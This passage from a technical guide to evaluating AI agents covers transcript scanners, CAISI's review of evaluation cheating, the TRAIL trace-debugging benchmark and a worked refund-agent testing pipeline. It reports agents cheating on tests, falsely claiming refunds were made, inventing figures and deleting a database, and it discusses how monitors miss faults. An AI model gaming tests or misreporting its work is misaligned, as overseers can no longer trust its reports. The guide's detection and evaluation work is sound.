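A text search suits signals with fixed wording. Scout's scanner for missing commands, for example, searches tool outputs for standard error messages and returns the name of each command that failed. A model is better for refusals and false claims, whose wording varies. Running both is useful during development, because the transcripts where their results differ are worth having a person read.

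Model-based scanners tend to overlook details in the middle of long transcripts. Splitting a transcript into chunks helps, but it can remove evidence the scanner needs. If the refund tool's reply is in one chunk and the agent's message "your refund is done" is in the next, a truthful agent will seem to be lying. METR repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor knew what the task was, but this wouldn't restore a tool result from the middle of the transcript. Dubois and colleagues kept whole transcripts for their refusal scanner because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

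Scanners sometimes report text that isn't in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring the model to cite the relevant passage. Citations reduce false claims and let a reviewer check a flag by opening one message instead of reading the whole transcript, which may be as long as a novel. They help much less with missed cases, because a "no" usually has no passage to cite.

To find what the scanner missed, people have to read some of the transcripts it did not flag. The MALT dataset, for example, includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed to be benign without reviewing them. From the runs it did review, METR estimates that about 490 of these, or 6%, are not benign, whereas it had confirmed only 171 natural examples of all the behaviours it was looking for.

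How much effort to spend on avoiding misses depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. This is rare and easy to confirm, so the scanner should flag anything suspicious, and a person can then dismiss the false alarms. A study of whether some behaviour makes agents fail needs to control both misses and false alarms, since either can bias the result.

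Teams can scan old transcripts at lower cost by using batch processing, since they don't need the results immediately. According to Meridian Labs, model providers typically charge half price for batches, which may take up to 24 hours to process. A team can also save money by testing a scanner on ten transcripts, then expanding the test to twenty and reusing the first ten answers.

### Runs that pass without solving the task

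The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has used models to scan transcripts of its own evaluations for cheating. It had too many transcripts for people to read, and it notes that spot checks can miss behaviour this rare.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system, which CAISI built on Inspect. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on each test, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and has an "other" category for anything new. The reviewing model also receives the original score and the intended solution. Without the solution, it would often be hard to tell an unusual but fair approach from a shortcut.

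Three models review each transcript, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and cite the relevant messages. CAISI's published results include only detections with an average rating of at least 5. One high rating is not normally enough, because ratings of 10, 1 and 1 average only 4. The threshold removes many false alarms, but it also discards a real case if only one model detects it.

CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests, while unsuccessful attempts were much more common. People confirmed every success CAISI reported. Unsuccessful attempts count as ordinary failures in the scores, but they are informative because a cheating method that fails on one test may work on another with weaker protections.

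CAISI cautions that its tool may have missed cases. UK AISI gave the same warning about a newer review of cheating on cybersecurity tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the counts as lower bounds.

### Docent and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Docent, Transluce's tool for searching transcripts, can do similar work. Its largest documented use here is in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared agents across nine benchmarks and analysed 2,184 transcripts from four of them. GPT-5 applied rubrics for six things, including violated instructions, failed tool calls and obstacles in the test environment.

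For the study of failures, they left out the τ-Bench runs, which reduced the set to 1,634 transcripts. These are some of the results:

| Test and behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: broke an instruction | 63% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench: failed to use a tool properly | 90% | 84% |
| CORE-Bench: blocked by the environment | 40% | 11% |
| AssistantBench (web research): blocked by the environment | 56% | 2% |

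Tool errors appeared in 90% of failed runs, but they were almost as common in successful runs, so they explain little of the difference in outcome. An evaluator who read only the failures might mistakenly blame the tools.

The gap on AssistantBench is largely a product of the rubric, which flagged only runs that ended without a final answer. Such runs can hardly succeed. The CORE-Bench figure is better evidence that broken environments hurt agents' performance, because its rubric didn't require a missing answer.

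The researchers also found that agents that recovered from an error were more likely to succeed. On CORE-Bench, 29% of runs with a recovery succeeded, compared with 10% of the others. Recovery may help, but agents may also recover and succeed more often on easier tasks. As *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* acknowledges, proving that an error caused a failure would require correcting the error and restarting the run from that point, which was too expensive.

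People checked some of the flags for three rubrics and agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, all 31 flags for agents verifying their work on CORE-Bench, and 94% of 36 flags for broken instructions on τ-Bench. They did not check unflagged runs, because confirming that a long transcript contains no fault takes much more work. The scanner's recall is therefore unknown. On AssistantBench, it flagged 67% of failed runs for breaking an instruction. If 87% of those flags were correct, at least 58% of the failed runs broke one, but the true share could be much higher.

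The analysis's most valuable discovery was the leaked test tasks that led Princeton to remove one τ-Bench scaffold's results. By then the team had spent about $1,000 on those runs.

### Starting without a question

Scout works best when the evaluator already knows what to look for. The scanner for false refund claims won't detect when the agent quotes prices in the wrong currency. Docent can start from a broader request, such as "find the main reasons why my refund agent fails".

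In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the user's coding agent writes a plan as a short program. One step might select 100 failed runs from the database. A language model then reads each run separately and describes what went wrong, and a final call groups the descriptions by cause. The user can inspect the plan and approve the model calls before they run. Transluce used this approach to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, comparing successful and failed runs on the same tasks.

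A group found this way suggests a behaviour to investigate, but its size is not a reliable count. If the model puts 20 of the 100 failures under "wrong currency", the real number could be higher, because a run with two faults may appear under only the more obvious one. Repeating the analysis might also divide the failures differently. And because the category is new, nobody has labelled any transcripts to check it against.

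The two tools overlap more than this contrast suggests. Transluce also lets users refine a vague idea such as "cheating" into a rubric and measure how common the behaviour is. Scout's users can also read transcripts in its viewer, or paste one into a chatbot and ask what happened. The leaderboard's researchers began with simple questions in Docent and gradually turned them into detailed decision rules.

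The shop could do the same with its currency problem by writing a Scout scanner from the 20 runs that Docent grouped together, then testing it on other conversations that people have labelled. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that the checking never ends because every judge needs another judge, but in practice it can stop at the human labels. Two reviewers should almost always agree on whether a currency is wrong, but they may disagree about evaluation awareness, and a better scanner would not settle that disagreement.

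## TRAIL: locating the step where a run went wrong

TRAIL is a benchmark for tools that read the trace of an agent's run, identify the faulty steps and classify each fault. Patronus AI, which sells evaluation software, released it in May 2025. A scanner can find every conversation in which the refund agent quoted the wrong currency, but to fix the agent, a developer also needs to know where the wrong currency came from, and the trace may have hundreds of steps.

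### What the annotators marked

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) includes 148 traces in OpenTelemetry format. In 117 of them, a manager agent and a search agent answer questions from GAIA, a test of research tasks that need web browsing and other tools. In the other 31, a single coding agent tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench. The researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on how much text it could print, partly to provoke mistakes.

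Four people with experience of debugging software read each model call and tool call in order. For every error, they recorded the span, the type, the evidence and the impact. They found 841 errors, or nearly six per trace, and sorted them into more than 20 types in three areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | inventing a fact, misreading a tool's output, choosing the wrong tool, badly formatted output |
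| System execution | a missing API key, a rate limit, a timeout |
| Planning and coordination | forgetting earlier information, repeating tool calls needlessly, drifting from the goal |

Labelling and checking one trace took about two hours. Checkers reviewed 63 traces and changed 5% to 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but people who can see an existing label are more likely to choose it than people who label the trace from scratch.

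Formatting errors and failures to follow an instruction make up 42% of the errors in TRAIL. System errors are rare but can do more damage. A tool's overall score therefore depends heavily on how well it detects ordinary mistakes.

### What the scores count

TRAIL has three measures:

- *Location accuracy* measures whether the tool flags the right spans.
- *Category F1* measures whether it names the right types of error, wherever they are in the trace. Common types count for more.
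- *Joint accuracy* requires the right type on the right span.

The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. The 11% that Patronus AI quotes for the whole benchmark is roughly the average of the two. The task is hard partly because the traces are long. The average SWE-bench trace has more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench traces at all.

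Later papers define TRAIL's accuracy metrics differently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation company Deepchecks, defines location accuracy as the share of flagged spans that match an annotated error. This is precision, so missed errors don't lower the score. It defines joint accuracy in the same way. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, defines joint accuracy as the share of annotated errors that the tool finds, which is recall and doesn't penalize false alarms. Both papers present their definitions as TRAIL's own.

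Ranking tools by precision instead of recall can reverse their order. Suppose a trace has ten faulty spans. One tool flags two spans, both faulty, and another flags 20, eight of them faulty. The first has higher precision (100% against 40%), but the second has higher recall (80% against 20%).

### Judging one span at a time

In most tests on TRAIL, a model judge receives the whole trace and has to list the errors. The Deepchecks framework splits this job into many small ones, which run in two directions.

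The bottom-up checks cover single steps. A judge scores each model call from 1 to 5 on how well the output follows its instructions and whether the reasoning is sound. It scores each tool call on whether it did what it was meant to do. A score below a threshold fails the span, and by default one failed span also fails every span above it in the tree.

In the top-down checks, a judge looks at everything an agent did and scores whether it followed its plan, whether its tool calls covered the question, whether it repeated calls needlessly and whether its final answer was complete. Madvil and colleagues don't explain how they fit the longest traces into a model's context.

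One GAIA run shows how the two directions work together. The question asks for the airflow figures of two items tested in a YouTube video:

1. A manager agent sends a search agent to find the figures.
2. The search agent tries to scroll down a page, but it gives the scrolling tool invalid arguments and gets an error. It makes the same mistake several times.
3. It reports that it couldn't find the figures.
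4. The manager agent answers "1325, 1250" anyway.

The annotators marked four types of fault in this run:

| Fault | Top-down checks | Bottom-up checks |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing relevant | found | missed |
| Repeated calls that kept failing | found | missed |
| Invalid arguments for the scrolling tool | missed | found |
| Invented figures | found | found |

Finding repetition requires comparing several steps, while an invalid argument is easiest to see in the call itself. The invented figures are visible both in a single step and across several, because no tool result supports them.

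The framework's explanations are less convincing than its flags. The final answer received a low score of 2 for reasoning, but according to the judge's explanation in the full trace, the answer "correctly represents the CFM values" (CFM is a unit of airflow). A developer who read that explanation would probably dismiss the flag, even though it was correct.

### From 29% to 82%

Madvil and colleagues compared their framework with whole-trace judges and with AgentCompass, a multi-stage pipeline that Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, built at Future AGI:

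| Judge | Location accuracy (GAIA / SWE-bench) | Joint accuracy (GAIA / SWE-bench) | Category F1 (GAIA / SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepchecks framework with GPT-5.4 | 82% / 86% | 62% / 64% | 0.55 / 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29% / 7% | 15% / 1% | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 34% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 0.35 / 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 26% / 7% | 9% / 0.3% | 0.24 / 0.33 |
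| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 55% / 24% | 18% / 5% | 0.39 / 0.15 |
| AgentCompass | 66% / 25% | 24% / 5% | 0.31 / 0.23 |

GPT-5.4 did almost three times as well on GAIA and 12 times as well on SWE-bench when it judged spans separately. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability.

The whole-trace scores are suspiciously low, however. Roughly 39% of GAIA spans and 19% of SWE-bench spans contain an error, based on span counts in the TRAIL paper that aren't fully consistent. If location accuracy is precision, flagging spans at random would score about 39% and 19%, which is better than GPT-5.4 did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched no faulty spans on SWE-bench, yet it named the types of error fairly well.

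Whole-trace judges may locate errors less accurately partly because they have to copy the right span identifier, a string of 16 random-looking characters, out of several hundred thousand tokens. When a framework shows the judge one span, the judge doesn't have to copy an identifier. AgentCompass gives its model a numbered outline of the trace, and it located errors much better than GPT-5.4 did, though it also uses Future AGI's own model. Giving GPT-5.4 the whole trace with the spans numbered 1, 2, 3 would show how much of the gap comes from copying.

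The framework also differs from the whole-trace judge in several ways at once, with shorter inputs, more model calls, detailed scoring criteria and top-down checks. Madvil and colleagues don't test these differences separately, and they ran the framework only with GPT-5.4. To show that the method matters more than the model, they would need to run the same framework with a weaker model.

Category F1 measures how well a system identifies the types of error in a trace, penalising both misses and false alarms. The framework's category F1 was 26% higher than GPT-5.4's on GAIA and 38% higher on SWE-bench, a much smaller advantage than a factor of 12.

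The framework has its own criteria, so an extra model translates its findings into TRAIL's categories before scoring. Madvil and colleagues consider this a handicap because the whole-trace judges are given TRAIL's categories from the start. The translation could also help, since the extra model re-examines each finding and only has to choose a label. It affects the category and joint scores, but if it only relabels spans and never drops any, it can't explain the gap in location accuracy.

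The treatment of long traces probably favours the whole-trace judges. GPT-5.4's score excludes the 6% of GAIA traces and 23% of SWE-bench traces that didn't fit into its context, whereas the framework had to judge every trace.

TRAIL's labels are a bigger concern. In one trace, an agent makes the same invalid tool call four times. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span twice and to the model's span twice, so a judge that applied either rule consistently would match only two of the four labels. In another trace, they marked a search as a wasteful repeat with an empty query, although the agent had sensibly simplified an overly specific query. Madvil and colleagues report these faults themselves. If such faults are common, even a perfect judge couldn't agree with the annotators much more than 80% of the time, and the framework's 86% is harder to interpret.

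Nearly everyone in this comparison has a commercial interest in the results. Deepchecks sells evaluation software, and its framework came first on every measure in its own study. Future AGI sells AgentCompass. Patronus AI sells a trace debugger called Percival, and VentureBeat's *Patronus AI debuts Percival to help enterprises monitor failing AI agents* reports that the company launched TRAIL alongside it. A benchmark that ordinary models fail helps market a specialised debugger. These interests make outside checks more valuable, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

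### Evidence from other groups

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested a similar idea at the data company Snowflake. They replaced one general judge with specialised judges for matters such as planning, tool calls and logical consistency. On a set of GAIA traces with 281 annotated errors, the specialised judges located 241, or 86%, while the best single judge located 138, or 49%. These percentages account for missed errors but not false alarms. Jia and colleagues also wrote the judges' instructions with examples from other TRAIL traces, so the instructions were partly tuned to the same kind of agent.

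The Snowflake result supports the view that dividing the work helps a lot. But the improvement is less than twofold, so the 12-fold gap on SWE-bench looks more like a failure of the whole-trace judge.

Newer models alone have not solved TRAIL. Raj and colleagues gave judges tools for reading parts of a trace, and in a single pass GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached joint accuracies of only 14% and 13%. Telling each judge three times to go back to the parts it had covered least raised the scores to 21% and 15%. Voting across four separate attempts cost more than a single attempt and gave a lower category F1.

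These joint scores can't be compared directly with the far higher 62% and 64% from Deepchecks, because one paper reports recall and the other precision. On category F1, which the two papers define similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.54 across both sets of traces after the extra searching. That is close to the Deepchecks framework's score on GAIA and well below its score on SWE-bench.

Neither group reran the Deepchecks framework, so its results still come from one company's study. Patronus AI's public *TRAIL* leaderboard has no entries after May 2025, so it can't be used to check them.

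### Other questions about a failed run

The task in TRAIL is to find every error in a trace, including harmless ones, whereas other benchmarks start from a failed run and the task is to find what caused the failure. Three of TRAIL's runs contain a marked error even though annotators gave them perfect overall scores. In one, the agent left out a closing tag at the end of its plan.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a tool has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best methods in 2025 found the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Knowing the agent is often enough to decide which team should investigate, but the team still has to work out what to fix.

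Newer models do much better here. The original study's step accuracy was 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. Raj and colleagues report 51.6% for GPT-5.5 on one part, using a prompt from the original study. These runs are short (the median is 2,400 tokens), so the judge can read everything at once. Asking GPT-5.5 to look again lowered its accuracy to 43.7%, because there was nothing new to find and it sometimes abandoned a correct answer. The claim that method matters more than the model therefore fits long traces better than short ones.

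Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs with the critical step and type of failure, and built a tool called *AgentRx* to find that step. The tool first writes rules for the task, such as "the agent must look up the order before issuing a refund". It then checks each step against the rules and logs every violation with its evidence, and a model judge uses the log to choose the critical step. They report that this located the critical step 75% better on average than earlier methods. An engineer can also check the log more easily than a judge's overall impression, but the log omits violations of any rule the tool failed to write.

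MAST is a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, based on 200 traces. It classifies failures but does not locate them. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes the list as covering poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or weak checks of the result. A team could use MAST to learn that most of its failures come from handoffs between agents, then use another tool to find the handoff that went wrong in a particular run.

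### First error, decisive error and cause

The step that a tool should name depends on the question. Suppose a customer has replaced her bank card, and the refund agent's run goes like this:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | The agent mistypes the order number, gets an error and corrects it |
| 4 | It loads an old copy of the customer's record, which still lists the old card |
| 5–29 | It discusses the return with her and checks the policy |
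| 30 | It sends $80 to the old card |
| 31 | It tells her that the money is on its way |

The *first error* is the typing mistake in step 2, which did no harm. The *decisive error* is the payment in step 30, because the agent can't take the money back. The *cause* is the stale record from step 4.

AgentRx's published instructions handle the typing mistake by having the judge skip any failure the agent later fixed and treat the first unfixed failure as the root cause. This rule would lead to step 4 only if the judge recognised step 4 as a failure, but the tool call succeeded and the record looked normal. A judge that reads this span alone cannot know that the record is out of date, so checking spans separately is a poor way to find this kind of fault.

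In some kinds of work, runs often continue long after a mistake. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the median distance from the root error to the end of the run ranges from 24 to 186 steps, depending on where the tasks come from.

Other benchmarks give the opposite impression. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs to look for a decisive step in each, meaning the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11%) had one. In the others, the agent had stopped too early and could still have finished the job, so they labeled the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end.

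Among failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, always naming the last step did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a tool beats the best simple rule of this kind. A tool with 80% accuracy is no improvement if always naming the last step is also 80% accurate.

Finding a faulty step doesn't prove that it caused the failure. To test whether the stale record did, the shop could restart the run at step 4 several times with the old record and several times with the current one, leaving everything else unchanged. If the money reaches the right card in nine of ten runs with the current record and in none with the old one, the record was almost certainly a cause.

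That may not be the only root cause. Asking the customer to confirm her card at step 29 would also have prevented the mistake, and the shop might find that easier than repairing its record system. *SIRCA* (2026) allows for this by scoring tools against a set of root causes for each run.

### Breaking things on purpose

Researchers can avoid disputes about labels by causing the fault themselves. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with five multi-agent applications. They put small programs between the agents and their tools to inject ten types of fault, such as a slow tool, a corrupted reply, a task sent to the wrong agent or a disabled safety check. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 250 traces with a fault and 25 without. They recorded each fault separately and removed all signs of the injection from the traces.

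Even with this clear ground truth, the judges did badly. The best one, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault 24.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types. The highest accuracy for locating the fault was 31%. Judges almost never noticed a disabled safety check, because the trace records only that the request passed. Showing the judge a fault-free run of the same task helped with some faults, and raised detection of an oversized tool reply by up to 55 percentage points, but judges still could not reliably detect a disabled safety check.

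These results don't carry over directly to TRAIL, because the injected faults come from the agent's environment and most of TRAIL's errors are made by the model itself. An injected fault also isn't always the reason a run failed, since an agent may recover from a slow tool and then make an unrelated mistake.

Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that measures how a fault affects the rest of a run. It injects the fault into a live system and records OpenTelemetry traces with and without it, so a developer can compare them step by step. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, delaying one model call by a second lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average, though the median increase was about 14 seconds. Some of this increase may be chance. Comparing it with the normal variation between fault-free runs would show how much of it the delay caused.

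## How the tools compare and work together

The seven tools do different jobs, and a team that deploys an agent usually needs several of them. Three score agents on prepared tasks, two deal mainly with live runs, and Scout searches records from both prepared tasks and live runs. The seventh, TRAIL, tests the tools that explain agents' failures rather than the agents themselves.

| | Examines | Runs | Takes as the right answer | Who sets the criteria | Output | Main cost | Misses |
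|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | answer, transcript or container | before release | a target for each sample | the test's author | scores, standard errors, logs | writing tasks and running agents | faults in the tasks and graders |
| τ-Bench Airline | final database and required facts | before release | the database a correct agent would leave | Sierra | pass or fail, pass^k | running the agent and simulated customer | skipped confirmations, the reason for a failure |
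| PaperBench | code, logs and results | before release | a rubric checked by one of the paper's authors | OpenAI with the paper's authors | weighted percentage | weeks of work per rubric, long runs | the judge's own errors, fatal faults behind partial credit |
| OpenTelemetry | steps, times, tokens and errors | mostly during use | none | the project sets the names, developers choose what to record | traces | instrumentation and storage | bad decisions that raise no error |
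| Langfuse | traces and sessions | mostly during use | none; judges, reviewers and feedback stand in | the product team | scored traces, test cases | judge calls and reviewers' time | rare failures outside the sample |
| Inspect Scout | transcripts | during or after a run | human labels, used to check the scanner | the scanner's author | a table of findings | model calls and labelling | behaviour nobody asked about |
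| TRAIL | a tool's list of errors in a trace | when choosing a diagnostic tool | annotators' labels | Patronus AI | accuracy of the tool | two hours of labelling per trace | whether an error caused the failure |

### Outcome or process

τ-Bench grades what the agent left behind, while Scout and the tools tested on TRAIL look at how it got there. A good process can end in a bad outcome, and the reverse. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote checklists of the steps a research agent should take and had a model judge tick them off. One question needed the points scored by older drivers in a Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1-mini got 97 out of 100 for following the procedure and gave the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but got 84, because it added up the points without the code tool that the checklist required.

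The study covers only 20 questions, and its checklists contain some debatable rules, such as requiring an agent to use a calculator even to add five small numbers. For the refund agent, it makes sense to grade the outcome every time, and to grade the process only for steps that are required whatever the outcome, such as the identity check.

### Prepared or live, score or finding, bought or built

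If the refund agent passes 84% of its offline tests and a judge passes only 70% of its live runs, the live requests may be harder or the judge may be stricter than the offline grader. The shop can find out by running the judge on the offline transcripts. If the judge passes about 84% of those too, strictness is probably not the reason.

A team can compare two versions of an agent by their overall scores, but a developer needs more detail to know what to change. A single finding, such as "the agent ignored the payment service's busy message", provides that detail. It isn't enough to decide which version is better, because the better version may have that fault but fewer others.

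Anthropic observes that many teams combine several tools, write their own framework or start with simple scripts. It advises picking a framework quickly and putting the effort into the tasks and graders. The shop has to write its own check against the refunds table, because the check depends on the shop's database and policy. Review queues and trace viewers are much the same for everyone, so a small company gains little by building them.

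### The refund agent's pipeline

Version 1.4 of the refund agent is live, and the shop wants to know whether to replace it with version 1.5. A complete pipeline has seven steps:

| Step | Tool | What it passes on | Where formats or records fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Inspect | a transcript and score for every sample | the log doesn't keep the container |
| Check of the tests | Scout and a person | faulty tasks and doubtful passes | little, since Scout reads Inspect logs |
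| Release decision | paired comparison | the gain and its margin of error | both logs must cover the same samples |
| Live tracing | OpenTelemetry | spans | messages are off by default |
| Sampled judging | Langfuse | scored traces and a queue of bad runs | some attributes can't be used as filters |
| Diagnosis | a span-by-span judge, Scout, replays | the suspected step and similar runs | Scout lists no Langfuse importer |
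| New regression test | Inspect | one more sample | the trace doesn't hold the database |

The shop runs both versions on the same 100 tasks in Inspect. Before anyone looks at the averages, Scout searches the logs for refusals, crashed tools and passes that didn't solve the task. It might find that the stand-in payment service never started in four tasks, so neither version could pass them. The shop fixes these tasks and runs both versions again.

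The check has to cover both versions equally. Developers are more inclined to read the failures of the version they have just written. If they fix only the tasks where version 1.5 was wrongly marked as failing, its score will rise even if it is no better than version 1.4.

### Is 84% better than 80%?

After the repairs, version 1.4 passes 80% of the tasks and version 1.5 passes 84%. Had the shop tested the two versions on separate samples of 100 tasks, each score would have its own standard error:

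- version 1.4: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 4.0 points
- version 1.5: √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100) = 3.7 points
- difference: √(4.0² + 3.7²) = 5.4 points

The four-point gain is smaller than its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −6.6 to 14.6 points, so the comparison does not establish an improvement. Two equally good versions would differ by at least four points in almost half of such comparisons.

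Using the same tasks for both versions helps, because some tasks are hard for any version and a sample with many hard tasks then lowers both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this as a free reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable. The calculation uses the difference on each task:

| | Version 1.5 passes | Version 1.5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 passes | 77 | 3 |
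| Version 1.4 fails | 7 | 13 |

Only the ten tasks with different results carry information about which version is better. If *c* is the share of tasks on which the result changed and *d* is the gain:

standard error = √((c − d²) / n) = √((0.10 − 0.04²) / 100) = 3.1 points

The interval narrows to between −2.1 and 10.1 points, which still includes zero. Version 1.5 won seven of the ten changed tasks, but ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 34% of the time.

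The formula is unreliable when very few results change. If version 1.5 had won four tasks and lost none, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the gain would barely count as significant. But four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 12.5% of the time. A sign test, which uses this coin calculation, is safer with so few changes. If there are no losses, it requires at least six wins to show a significant gain.

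The shop would need about 480 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of four points, assuming it runs both versions on the same tasks and a tenth of the results change. If it tested each version on a separate sample, it would need about 1,440 tasks per version.

Pairing helps more when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If every task is equally difficult and each result is down to luck, pairing makes no difference and the standard error stays at 5.4 points. Running each task ten times would cut it to 1.7 points. To judge how much pairing would help, a team can run each task a few times and look at how much the results vary.

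Inspect's users can automate this with `compare_evals()`, which matches the samples in two logs and tests the difference for significance. The function is part of a package that Sinha describes in *Tracking and Debugging AI Safety Evaluations with Inspect AI and MLflow*.

Trying many versions brings back the risk of a false gain. If a team runs independent tests of ten useless prompt changes against version 1.4 at the usual 5% level, there is a 22% chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes sound comparison of more than two models as statistically challenging. A simple precaution is to rerun the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

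The shop could still adopt version 1.5 without a proven gain. If version 1.5 costs half as much to run and the shop would accept a loss of up to three points, the paired interval supports the change, because its lower end is −2.1. Somebody should still read the three tasks that only version 1.4 passed. If version 1.5 paid the wrong person in one of them, the shop should fix that before release, regardless of the average score.

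The shop could also give each version to half its customers and compare real outcomes. Anthropic notes that such A/B tests measure effects on actual users but are slow. If live success rates were also 80% and 84%, a shop with 50 refund requests a day would need about two months to have the same 80% chance of detecting the gain.

### From the live agent to Langfuse

Once version 1.5 is live, its spans go to Langfuse through OpenTelemetry. The two fit together fairly well, but Langfuse's *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* shows several places where they don't:

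- Langfuse puts attributes it doesn't recognise in a catch-all field that users can't filter on directly. If the shop records the order number as `refund.order_id`, it can see the number in a trace but can't search for order 1042. Renaming it `langfuse.observation.metadata.order_id` solves this, at the price of a name that only suits Langfuse.
- If a span arrives without an end time, Langfuse copies the start time, so a slow refund call can appear to have taken no time at all.
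- By default, Langfuse's library concentrates on spans related to language models. A payment call recorded by ordinary web instrumentation may therefore be missing from the trace.
- Langfuse accepts data over HTTP but not over gRPC, another common way to send it. Langfuse warns customers moving from Arize AX about this, because Arize's library uses gRPC by default.

Any of these problems can occur without an error message, so the shop should send one known refund through the system and compare the trace with what happened before relying on any dashboard.

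Langfuse then runs a judge on a sample of the traces, and the shop's own code compares every claimed refund with the refunds table. A reviewer reads the runs that fail either check and finds one in which the agent told a customer that her refund was on its way although the payment service had been busy.

### Getting the traces into Scout

The reviewer now wants to know how many other customers received the same false message. A Scout scanner could find those cases, but it needs the live runs as transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Sources* documents importers for Arize Phoenix, LangSmith, Logfire, Weave and Claude Code, and the company also lists MLflow as a source. Langfuse is on neither list, so the shop has to write a converter.

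Meridian Labs' *Importing Transcripts* explains how. The most important fields are an ID and the messages:

```python
async def to_transcript(session):
    return Transcript(
        transcript_id=session["id"],
        source_type="langfuse",
        messages=await messages_from_openai(session["messages"]),
    )
```

This converter uses the session ID, not the trace ID. The ready-made importers for Phoenix and LangSmith instead turn each trace into one transcript. If each customer message starts a new trace, a conversation with ten of them becomes ten transcripts, which can cause the same false alarms as splitting a transcript into chunks.

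Using sessions creates another problem, because Scout never inserts the same ID twice. This lets a team resume an interrupted import safely, but if the shop imports a session on Monday and the customer writes again on Tuesday, Scout won't add Tuesday's messages. The shop can wait to import a conversation until it is closed, or give the longer version a new ID and remove the old one from the scan.

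Imports can also lose content. According to release notes from Meridian Labs (2026), the Phoenix importer arrived in February 2026, and an update the same day improved how it captured tool calls from Anthropic's and Google's models. If a tool result were missing, an agent's correct report of a refund would look like a false claim. Before scanning thousands of imported runs, the shop should check that a few of them include the tool results.

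Converting records is a general problem because the platforms were not designed around one format. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) addresses this by reducing every run to an ordered list of components, each with a role and some text. A model can read this list easily, but it has no separate fields for start times or parent spans. A developer who wants to know which of two overlapping calls came first therefore has to check the original trace.

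### From a diagnosis to a new test

Scout finds 40 similar conversations. To see where one went wrong, the shop can give its trace to a judge that examines each span separately, the method that did well on TRAIL. This trace has only five steps, so an engineer can read it in a few minutes. The tool returned "busy, try again later", and the agent took this to mean the payment would go through later.

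Longer runs with several agents need more detailed records. For their fault-injection study, Zhang and colleagues collected Langfuse traces that also showed which agent acted, what it passed to other agents and the result of each safety check. If a refund trace left out the safety checks, an engineer couldn't tell whether the payment had passed a check or the check had never run.

The engineer suspects the wording of the tool's reply and replays the run, as in the stale customer record example, with the reply changed to "payment failed, no money sent". If the new wording changes the result, the shop can change the tool as well as the prompt.

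The last step is to add a regression test in Inspect. The case saved in Langfuse supplies the sample's input and target, but the shop still has to add the order record and the stand-in "busy" tool by hand. Cases saved in other platforms would probably lack these too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record agent runs, finds that few formats combine messages, tool calls, reasoning and changes to outside systems.

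Before adding the test, the shop should run it ten times on version 1.5, the unrepaired agent. If all ten trials pass, the test has probably failed to recreate the fault, and a pass by version 1.6 won't show that the repair worked.

Moving data from tests to monitoring platforms is easier than moving it back. inspect-mlflow's *Tracing Hook* turns an Inspect run into a tree of spans, with a branch for each sample and separate spans for its model calls, tool calls and scores. Developers can then read test runs in the same kind of viewer they use for live ones. Moving data from a monitoring platform into a test takes the manual work described above, because a record of a run doesn't contain everything needed to run it again.

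### Where narrow instruments belong

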